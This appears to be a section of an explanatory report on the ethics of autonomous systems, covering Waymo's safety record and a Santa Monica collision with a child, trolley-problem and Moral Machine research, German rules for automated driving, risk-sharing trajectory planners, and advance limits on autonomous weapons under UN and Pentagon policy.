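Once enough self-driving cars are on the road, people can check the claims in a safety case against actual crashes. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is about nine times the 30 million miles in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' estimate, but less than 1% of the 30 billion miles.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the five areas where its cars drove the miles being compared. It counts every crash of a given type, regardless of who was at fault.

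| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 182 | About 1,023 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% fewer |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |

Waymo's crash data comes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo excludes freeways from the human figures and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This correction makes the comparison more favorable to Waymo, but the reduction would still be about 74% without it.

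The reduction also varies between cities, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar, and most of the gap comes from the much higher rate for human drivers in San Francisco.

Some differences between the two groups remain. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and none of its cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that also favours Waymo, but less strongly. The study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. In Austin, however, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's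 own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a longer period and leave out crashes without injuries.

Flaws in the method are unlikely to explain a difference this large. The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the present mix of drivers would on the same streets. They can't show that the cars match a competent and careful driver, because the human group includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way.

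The smallest clear reduction was in crashes where the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another. Waymo's cars were in 88 such injury crashes, 48% fewer than expected, and these make up almost half of their remaining injury crashes. Under RSS, Waymo would normally be at fault only for those in which its car was behind.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), she ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off, when other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported that she had minor injuries. It was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes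 Child Outside Elementary School*.

Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before it hit her. The company also used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h), as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the computer's faster reaction probably spared the child much worse injuries.

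But the comparison begins when the child appears, presumably with the human driver already travelling at 17 mph. A competent and careful driver might have slowed to, say, 10 mph on seeing the school, the children and the double-parked cars, and then could not have hit her at 14 mph.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings. It planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether they obey the speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

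A slightly lower speed could have made a big difference. With the same braking, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance can stop completely within that distance from about 16 mph. But even 16 mph might still have been too fast if the child had run out a metre closer to the car. The fourth rule of RSS, which covers places with poor visibility, raises the same problem. Someone has to decide how close to the car a hidden child might appear, and how fast she might be running, before the rule can be used to set a speed for passing a parked SUV near a school.

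## Choosing who bears the risk when a collision cannot be ruled out

Whoever decides how fast a car may pass a parked SUV near a school also decides how much to delay the passengers to reduce the risk to a child who might be hidden behind the SUV. Most public debate about such choices has started from a much rarer case, in which the car is certain to kill someone and the only choice is who.

### The trolley comparison

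In the best-known version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the self-driving car version, five people run into the road, and the car can miss them only by swerving onto the pavement and killing a pedestrian.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that programming a car differs too much from a bystander's choice in a trolley case for the comparison to help much. The bystander decides alone, in seconds, about people in plain view, whereas engineers, managers and regulators settle a car's behaviour together, long before any collision, without knowing whom it will affect. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, adds that trolley cases include only a few facts, set aside questions of responsibility and stipulate the outcome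 of each choice. People who program cars have to work with probabilities and may later have to answer for the result in court.

Fault also matters, because in traffic one person's recklessness has often created the danger, whereas the people on the trolley tracks are all equally innocent. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, cites the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, who think it may be fair to make the reckless person bear more of the risk.

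Others doubt that cars will ever face these dilemmas. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face one, and a car going too fast to avoid one probably lacks the control to choose. Rebecca Davnall argues that if the brakes work, braking hard is always safer than swerving.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) replies that imaginary cases can be useful even if they never happen, just as the ideal gas law is useful although no gas is ideal. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and a self-driving car could save the crowd by ramming him. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill him. Keeling thinks it would be permitted to brake instead, which suggests that it matters whether the car does harm or merely allows it. He also argues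 that uncertainty doesn't make such cases irrelevant, because nobody can weigh the chances of different outcomes without first deciding how bad each one is.

The right answer to a trolley case may not be the right thing to program into a car. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car on many unavoidable crashes. The other objects that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes. If the second programmer is right, the car that saves the most lives overall may sometimes hit five people when it could have hit one.

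### Cars that people admire but would not buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of people in the United States for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, support for the sacrifice averaged 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number of pedestrians it would save.

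The third survey asked people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member, and to rate out of 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would minimise casualties. Participants still thought sacrificing the passengers was moral. They wanted other people to drive the self-sacrificing cars, which would make everyone safer, but wanted a protective car for themselves.

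A law could require all self-driving cars to minimise casualties, but the sixth survey suggests that this might put buyers off. Its 393 participants rated their likelihood of buying an unregulated car at a median of 59, compared with 21 for a car regulated in this way. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the switch to safer cars. If self-driving cars saved 1,000 lives a year and the law saved another ten, a four-day delay in adopting the cars would cancel out a year's benefit from the law.

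The warning depends on what people said in 2015 about cars that hardly any of them had ridden in. It also applies less to robotaxis, because someone who hails a Waymo doesn't buy the car or choose its software. But manufacturers do face the conflict. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes representative, said the company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first. After an outcry, he said his remarks had been taken out of context.

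Some philosophers would let owners decide, with a setting that one group calls an "ethical knob". Patrick Lin has called this a terrible idea, because some owners might choose racist settings. Nyholm suggests a possible compromise, in which every car must stay within common limits but owners may choose more altruistic settings than those limits require. This would at least keep owners from shifting extra risk onto pedestrians, who have no say in the setting.

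### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of these preferences. It used a website called the Moral Machine to collect nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 pictures of a self-driving car that was about to kill one of two groups, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The groups could differ in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species (some were pets). The website also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car would have to swerve. It combined these factors at random so that the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

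Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Visitors also tended to spare people of higher status, but had only weak preferences between passengers and pedestrians, or between swerving and staying on course.

Countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers named Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

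Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries. Collecting millions of answers doesn't solve this problem, because if people who like technology were more likely to visit the site, a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of their views. The pictures also presented every death as certain and every victim's age as known, and no car's sensors could guarantee either.

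#### When equal treatment is an option

Visitors to the Moral Machine also had no way to say that a car should ignore a characteristic such as sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in Britain and the United States. About half had to choose which group to save, and 87.7% of those choosing between men and women saved the women. The other half could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

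In a published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the third option was more attractive because, unlike the first two, it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray had already tried a version in which the car would still decide whom to kill but would ignore personal features. In that version, support for treating men and women equally remained at 92.6%, but support for treating young and old people equally fell from 77% to 61%.

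The reply also reported data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who set sliders to show how much each factor should count, with equal treatment at the midpoint. They most often chose the midpoint for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age. The preference for sparing high-status people seems to have been a bias that users didn't endorse when asked directly, while the preference for sparing the young looks more genuine.

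A car can also treat people equally in more than one way. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out that it can ignore personal characteristics by staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the two types of victim. In each of their dilemmas, 102 participants could choose to save one person, save the other or apply one of these rules. They chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. But when the choice was between a child and an elderly person, they chose an impartial rule only 41% of the time. The sample was small, but the results suggest that even the wording of the impartial option can change which policy appears to have majority support.

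### Whether public preference can justify a constraint

Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers need to know what the public thinks, because a rule that ethicists agree on is useless if people object to it so strongly that they reject the cars. They don't claim that policymakers must follow the majority, but on their view, a government that goes against the survey results by refusing to favour children should expect anger when a car kills a child and be ready to explain its decision.

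Nyholm describes the objections of the philosopher John Harris, who thinks rules about life and death should come from slow legal and moral deliberation, not from quick reactions to cartoons. Nyholm notes that surveys like these don't ask people for their reasons, and that respondents' answers can be inconsistent. Nobody could defend a rule that everyone else's car must minimise casualties while their own protects them.

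Bigman and Gray give what may be the most convincing reason for caution. If the website had made people choose between Black and white victims, the totals might have shown a racial bias. That would not have justified cars that discriminate by race, or even shown that people wanted them. Majority support doesn't make it fair to put someone at greater risk because of who they are.

The case for following public preference is stronger when a constraint affects everyone in roughly the same way, as a speed limit does. People can reasonably disagree about how much time they would give up for safety, and no expert knows the correct answer. Even then, visitors to a website can't approve the limit and be accountable for it, so someone else has to.

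### The German rules

Germany set up a commission to do that slower deliberation. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and executives from two carmakers. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, several of which deal with unavoidable collisions:

- Cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
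- Cars may not distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition.
- Nobody may "offset victims against one another", although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The rule on personal features contradicts the preference for saving children, one of the strongest in the Moral Machine data. The rule still allows a car to recognise a child. The car may need to do so to predict that she could run into the road, and it can slow down for that reason without valuing her life more than an older person's.

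The rule on numbers is harder to interpret, because sparing five people by hitting one looks much like offsetting victims. One way to reconcile the rule's two halves is to consider when people make the decision. Engineers who program cars to injure as few people as possible don't yet know who will be in the larger group, and the policy may lower the risk for everybody. This defence fails for someone who is usually in the smaller group. A person who often walks alone on the pavement could be worse off if cars swerve there to spare groups in the road, and the rule about uninvolved people seems to protect that person.

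The Commission also held that engineers can't fully standardise a genuine choice between one life and another. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court might excuse the driver after considering the circumstances. The Commission saw no easy way to turn such a judgement into a general rule beforehand. This is a serious objection to approving dilemma rules in advance, though any car facing such a choice will still do something, even if it only brakes.

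In 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas and made several of these rules legal requirements. A vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The Act doesn't say whether the general duty to reduce harm allows a car to hit one person to spare five.

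### Dividing risk between people

A car rarely knows that someone will die, but it continually chooses between paths that put different people at slightly different risk. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed software that makes this choice explicit. It generates many possible paths for the next few moments and calculates a risk for each person on each path:

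risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm is scored from 0 to 1 and reflects the chance of a serious injury, which the researchers estimated from American crash records. The score depends on the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and point of impact, and whether a person is inside a vehicle. The software does not use age or gender.

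In the simple collision formula the software uses, each party's change in speed depends on the other's share of the total mass, so the lighter party's speed changes more. If an 1,800 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.5 m/s.

The software first discards paths on which a risk exceeds a set maximum, as long as an acceptable path remains. For instance, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too dangerous. It then compares the remaining paths by comfort, progress and risk. The risk score combines four principles:

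- Keep the total risk low.
- Keep differences in risk between people small.
- Keep the worst possible harm to any one person low, even if it is improbable.
- Give somewhat less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger.

So the maximum works like a hard limit with an emergency exception, while the four principles are weighted preferences.

The fourth principle is the most contentious. Geisslinger and colleagues hope it will discourage people from stepping in front of cars on purpose, and they never let the discount reach 100%. But they concede software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. The principle also assigns a little responsibility to every motor vehicle according to its mass, which protects pedestrians and cyclists.

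#### A choice between two paths

Suppose a car has to pass a pedestrian on a narrow road. Path A stays close to her, while path B moves away from her towards oncoming traffic. For simplicity, only she and the car's one passenger are at risk.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's risk | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Total | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.010 | 0.006 |
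| Difference between the two | 0.009 | 0 |

A car programmed to minimise total harm takes path A, while one programmed to protect the worst-off person takes path B, which lowers the pedestrian's risk by 40% compared with path A but makes the passenger's six times as high. A car programmed to put its passenger first also takes path A, so a company could defend that programming as minimising total harm.

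The result can depend on settings that few people would notice. If the car combines average risk with the difference between the two people's risks, it takes path B unless average risk is weighted more than 18 times as heavily as the difference. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.008 rules out path A before the car compares the two paths. If the pedestrian crossed on a red light and the car discounts her risk by 30%, the total risk becomes 0.008 for A and 0.010 for B, which strengthens the case for A.

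Even "protect the worst-off" has more than one meaning. The software's third principle depends only on how severe a collision would be, not how likely it is. Suppose that path A gives the pedestrian a 2% chance of harm rated 0.5, path B gives her a 0.75% chance of harm rated 0.8, and any harm to the passenger would be rated below 0.5. The pedestrian's risk (probability times harm) is still 0.010 on path A and 0.006 on path B, but the third principle selects path A because its worst collision is milder. An approver who agreed to protect the worst-off might have expected path B.

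#### What the simulation found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, weighting the principles equally. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, their planner kept the car's own risk close to the selfish planner's and considerably reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The reduction in risk for people outside the car was larger than the increase for those inside it.

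In the simulated crashes, harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in their risk model. The test therefore shows that the software can redistribute the risk it estimates, but is much weaker evidence that the software would redistribute injuries. Because the simulated road users never reacted to the car, the researchers left the principle about responsibility out of the test.

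They want society to agree on the weights and the maximum risk for real roads, and don't propose values themselves. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that planners usually treat risk as possible harm to the automated car, and proposes a planner that can switch to the perspective of any other road user. Such a planner could show an approver the risk that the same manoeuvre poses to a cyclist beside the car.

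### Speed and passing distance

Most decisions about who bears risk are part of routine driving rather than dilemmas. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises Lin's argument that a car's moral choices include braking, following distance and how it passes cyclists. Cars make these choices on almost every trip.

If a child runs out 10 metres ahead on a street with parked cars on both sides, a car that responds in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can just stop from 40 km/h. From 50 km/h, it hits her at about 31 km/h. The higher speed saves the passengers nine seconds over 500 metres, but the child bears most of the risk.

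Passing distance works in a similar way. A car that leaves a cyclist an extra half metre may have to move closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts some risk to its own passengers and to other drivers. It can also wait behind the cyclist, which delays its passengers. If 3,000 cars each pass 20 cyclists a day, the fleet makes about 22 million passes a year. If a narrower gap raises the chance of hitting a cyclist from one in five million to two in five million per pass, the fleet will hit about four more cyclists every year. No single pass would look like a moral decision, and a few hundred test drives would almost certainly not reveal the difference.

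The German Ethics Commission asks for cars that drive defensively, anticipate danger and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Limits on speed and passing distance can put much of this into practice. They are also easier to check than a rule about whom to hit when a collision is unavoidable, because a car's logs can record how much room it left each cyclist, while years might pass without a real case to test the rule.

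## Limits set before launch for drones and other autonomous weapons

Armed forces relied on limits set in advance long before carmakers did. The Phalanx gun entered service on American warships in 1980. Its radar detects an approaching object and measures the object's speed and course, and its computer determines whether the object threatens the ship. In automatic mode, the gun then fires without further approval from the crew, who made their decision when they switched it to that mode.

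Few people object to this. Even Asaro, who wants a human decision about every life taken, would let treaty negotiators debate an exemption for missile defences. People accept the gun largely because its target, an object flying towards a warship at hundreds of metres per second, is almost certainly a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), lists missiles among "military objectives by nature", which are military regardless of how they are being used.

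The gun's location also helps. It protects one ship and reaches about a mile, mostly over open water, so officers can find out what else is nearby. The crew usually leaves it in automatic mode only while they expect an attack, and they are aboard to switch it off. They couldn't do so in time to interrupt a burst at a missile 4 seconds away, but they could prevent the gun from firing another burst.

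These conditions make mistakes rarer but don't prevent all of them. In the Gulf in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from a missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and four of its rounds hit the Missouri.

Moving a weapon to a new place can also make a new limit necessary. The US Army put Phalanx guns on land in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Rounds that missed would have fallen on the people living around the base, so the Army's version fires rounds that self-destruct in the air.

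A drone that searches a town for military vehicles has hardly any of the ship's advantages:

| | Phalanx on a warship | Drone hunting over a town |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Fast object heading for the ship | Vehicle that looks military |
| Place | About a mile around the ship | Streets the commander may never have seen |
| Time | While the crew expects an attack | Perhaps hours, possibly with no radio link |
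| Bystanders | Usually few | Thousands, who move around |

Such drones already exist, though people disagree about how common they are. An Associated Press report, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, cites activists who say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, seems to overstate the change when it says the war in Ukraine has left the requirement that a human approve every lethal attack "effectively dead".

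### What a commander can limit

The campaign group Article 36 told UN negotiators that "human control" is only shorthand and that more specific rules have to give it substance, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts. The *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), would have states limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. It would also have them ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself.

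#### Target type

With a limit on target type, the commander knows what kind of object the drone will try to hit. The limit works best for objects that are always military, such as tanks, because other objects can change use between launch and strike. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, so better cameras on the drone would not reveal the change. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

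#### Area

A commander can use a boundary to identify which people and buildings might be at risk. Before launch, staff can mark the hospitals inside it, study the traffic and move the boundary if necessary.

The drone also needs an accurate position to stay within its limits. Suppose the enemy jams satellite navigation and the drone estimates its position from its own movements, with an error of up to 2% of the distance flown. After 10 km, it could be 200 metres from its estimated position. To be sure of staying inside a square with 2 km sides, it must keep 200 metres from every edge, which leaves only 64% of the square to search. An enemy who feeds it a false position could cause a larger error. *Hollow Control*, another article from the Lieber Institute, warns that people can remain in command while an attacker corrupts the information they depend on.

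#### Duration

A time limit restricts how much can change between the approval and the last attack. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a civilian covers 14 metres during a missile's ten-second flight but almost 1.7 km in 20 minutes. A recent picture of the street is still a fair guide to who is there after ten seconds, but it is of little use for locating any particular person after 20 minutes.

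A drone's time limit should run from when the information it acts on was gathered, rather than from launch. If the reconnaissance flight was three hours before launch, a drone with a 30-minute limit that starts at launch may be acting on information three and a half hours old.

#### Number of attacks

If each attack has a 2% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, ten attacks have an 18% chance of hitting at least one, assuming the errors are independent. They may not be, because a drone that mistakes one model of delivery lorry for a rocket launcher will probably do so every time it sees one. A limit of ten attacks is useful in either case, because no more than ten can go wrong before a person looks at the results.

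For a swarm, the limit has to cover the whole group, because 50 drones that may each attack once can make 50 attacks. If jamming keeps the drones from communicating, they can't keep a shared count of attacks. The commander can avoid relying on that count by sending fewer drones, so that their individual limits add up to no more than the group limit.

#### Deactivation

A stop command sent by radio is a live override, and it fails if the enemy jams the link. A timer that disables the warhead is a limit set in advance and works without a link. The December draft accepts either, because it joins the two with "and/or". Only the timer gives much assurance for a drone that may lose contact.

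States have accepted exact numbers for such timers before. Since 1996, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the UN experts meet, has had rules for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Mines can be tested against these figures. The December draft contains no comparable figures for drones, and a suitable time limit would depend heavily on the mission. The approval should also specify where a drone will come down if it switches itself off over a town.

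### Limits and the laws of war

The laws of war impose three main duties on people who plan or carry out an attack. Distinction requires them to attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require them to do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules. The December draft applies all three to autonomous weapons and assigns the duties to states and people, not machines.

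#### Distinction

Whether a weapon can distinguish military from civilian objects well enough depends on where it operates. Suppose a drone's software recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. Over a desert with five military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, about one in 240 of the targets it selects would be civilian. In a town with the same five military vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones, it would select about five military vehicles and ten civilian ones, so about two thirds of its targets would be civilian.

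A drone's software can be equally accurate in a desert and in a town, but it will have more civilian objects to misidentify in the town. A commander who knows only its error rate can't tell whether the drone is fit for use, and a test in the desert would make it look excellent. Limits on area are therefore part of distinction, because they determine how many civilian objects the drone could confuse with targets.

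People are harder to distinguish than vehicles, because a person's legal protection can change in a second. A soldier becomes protected when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. If the approved target is "a person carrying a rifle", a man who has raised his hands still matches it if the rifle is on his back. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of unlawful attacks. It wants to ban weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It also fears that police forces would acquire them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort.

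This case for a ban is stronger than the case against autonomous weapons in general. Soldiers surrender in many ways, some of them while lying injured in the dark. Software might learn to recognise surrender, but the people approving the weapon would have to be confident that it could recognise all of these ways.

#### Precautions

Commanders can take many precautions before launch, such as choosing a smaller warhead, attacking when the streets are empty or warning residents. The duty to call off an attack is harder to fulfil in advance, because it depends on somebody noticing that the situation has changed, and nobody will notice if the drone has no radio link.

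The commander can give the drone a list of signs that cancel an attack, such as a red cross on a roof or a crowd near the target. Like the firefighting drone's exceptions, these cover only what someone thought of.

An approval may need to justify the choice of an autonomous weapon as well as the limits on it, because what is feasible depends on the alternatives available. A ship with 4 seconds to protect itself has no better option than an automatic gun. An army that could have used a drone with a working video link, but sent one without it to save money on operators, would find it harder to argue that it had done everything feasible.

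### Whether proportionality can be judged beforehand

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar vehicle in a town square. The drone's warhead injures people within 15 metres, an area of about 700 square metres. At dawn, with one person for every 2,000 square metres, the expected number of people in that area is 0.35. On market day, with one person for every 10 square metres, it is about 70. A judgement made about the square at dawn therefore no longer applies once the market opens, even though the target and weapon are the same.

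Defenders of advance approval can point out that commanders have always judged proportionality before they know the result, and that artillery crews can't recall a shell after firing it. The law assesses commanders on the information reasonably available when they decide, so an attack doesn't become unlawful just because a civilian unexpectedly walks into the blast.

A shell goes to a place that someone chose, whereas a searching drone may strike anywhere inside its boundary. Suppose a drone is searching for a radar vehicle that is equally likely to be parked in any of 400 places. A strike would injure an average of 0.3 civilians at 380 of them, and 15 at the other 20, which are beside schools. The average over all 400 places is about one civilian. A commander who considers the radar important enough to risk injuring one civilian could approve the mission on that basis, and the drone might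 then strike beside a school, where an average of 15 injuries was predictable before launch.

Excluding the 20 places beside schools solves this problem. The expected harm falls to 0.3 wherever the drone finds the vehicle, and the commander gives up only 5% of the chances to hit it. This is a good argument for detailed boundaries, but they work only if the staff know where the schools are and whether families are now sheltering somewhere else.

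A more cautious method is to assume the largest number of civilians who could be present at any time during the mission. If the attack would be proportionate even then, their movements won't change that judgement. Missile defence at sea often passes this test. In a town, the largest possible number is so high that few attacks would pass.

The commander could instead have the drone count people and hold fire if it detects more than two within 15 metres. This rule accounts for how crowded the market is, but it doesn't protect people the camera can't see. If the street is empty but forty residents are asleep in the building beside the vehicle, the drone would count nobody and the rule would allow it to fire.

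The number also assumes a certain military advantage, which can change as quickly as the crowd. Two civilian injuries might be proportionate while the radar is guiding missiles at aircraft overhead, but excessive an hour later when the aircraft have left. Although the drone can count people in the street, it probably can't tell how much the radar still matters. The advantage can also change between strikes when the drone may attack several targets. If destroying two of four radars is enough to open a safe route for the aircraft, the third strike endangers as many civilians as the first but achieves much less.

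A commander can judge proportionality in advance only by setting an upper bound on civilian harm and a lower bound on military advantage that will both hold until the weapon stops. These bounds should be based on the most civilians and the least advantage that the commander can reasonably expect. This may be realistic at sea or along a front line that civilians have left. Over an inhabited town, it would usually require limiting the drone to such a small area and short time that it could do little searching for targets.

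### Limits that are themselves wrong

A weapon can obey every limit and still carry out an unlawful attack if the people who set the limits made a mistake or intended the harm. Suppose a commander declares an area closed and approves attacks on anyone moving inside it. Civilians who stay behind keep their legal protection, so the approval is unlawful. A drone that follows the order perfectly is more dangerous to them than one that often fails. Soldiers given the same order might refuse, or at least hesitate when they see a woman carrying water.

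Perhaps more often, a limit is too coarse. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* concerns Ukrainian long-range drone strikes that, starting in mid-July 2026, hit more than 20 warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. The law requires each object attacked to contribute effectively to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage. One warehouse might store drone parts while another stores children's shoes.

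Planners may have checked each building before those strikes. But if a commander gave an autonomous drone the target type "warehouses of this company", the drone could easily apply that limit and would strike buildings without the individual check that the law requires. Its logs would show no breach, so auditors have to examine the reasons for a limit as well as the machine's compliance with it.

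### The American rules

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every attack, but the weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. This is a sensible fallback, although a drone without a radio link can only end the attack.

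Most new autonomous weapons also need senior review before formal development and again before troops receive them. At each stage, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

Defences like Phalanx are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them, they protect a crewed ship or an occupied base from sudden or massed attacks, and they target objects rather than people. Much the same conditions first made Phalanx acceptable. The exemption would not cover a drone searching for targets over a town.

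The senior review makes three named offices responsible for the decision to build a weapon, but the reviewers can't judge whether a strike would be proportionate in a place they know nothing about. The commander who sends the weapon out has to make that judgement, which matters even more now that the April 2026 targeting doctrine moves towards AI-initiated action.

### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

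The UN's expert group had three years, with 30 days of formal meetings, to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. It officially adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but the chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

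The final text is weaker than the December draft, which had only provisional support, on the understanding that no part was agreed until the whole text was. Human Rights Watch lists several deletions. France names other missing elements in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report |
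|---|---|---|
| Ethics | People give "due regard" to ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Design and development | Rules apply to design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Law covered | International law, in particular the laws of war | Only the laws of war |
| Changes to the mission | Weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | Absent, according to France |
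| Modified weapons | Review after significant modifications | Absent, according to France |

The missing rule about mission parameters matters most for advance approval. If a weapon can widen its own search area or add a target type, the commander's approval no longer describes what it will do. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the rule in the last week of talks, when it was still in the text along with restrictions on the type of target, time, space and number of attacks. Panama later complained that the adopted report lacked some of the practical guidance on human control. The December list of limits should therefore not be cited as agreed by states.

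The restriction to military targets had been removed even earlier. The December draft would have confined the weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. The ICRC noted with regret that by July the text no longer limited them to military objectives by nature.

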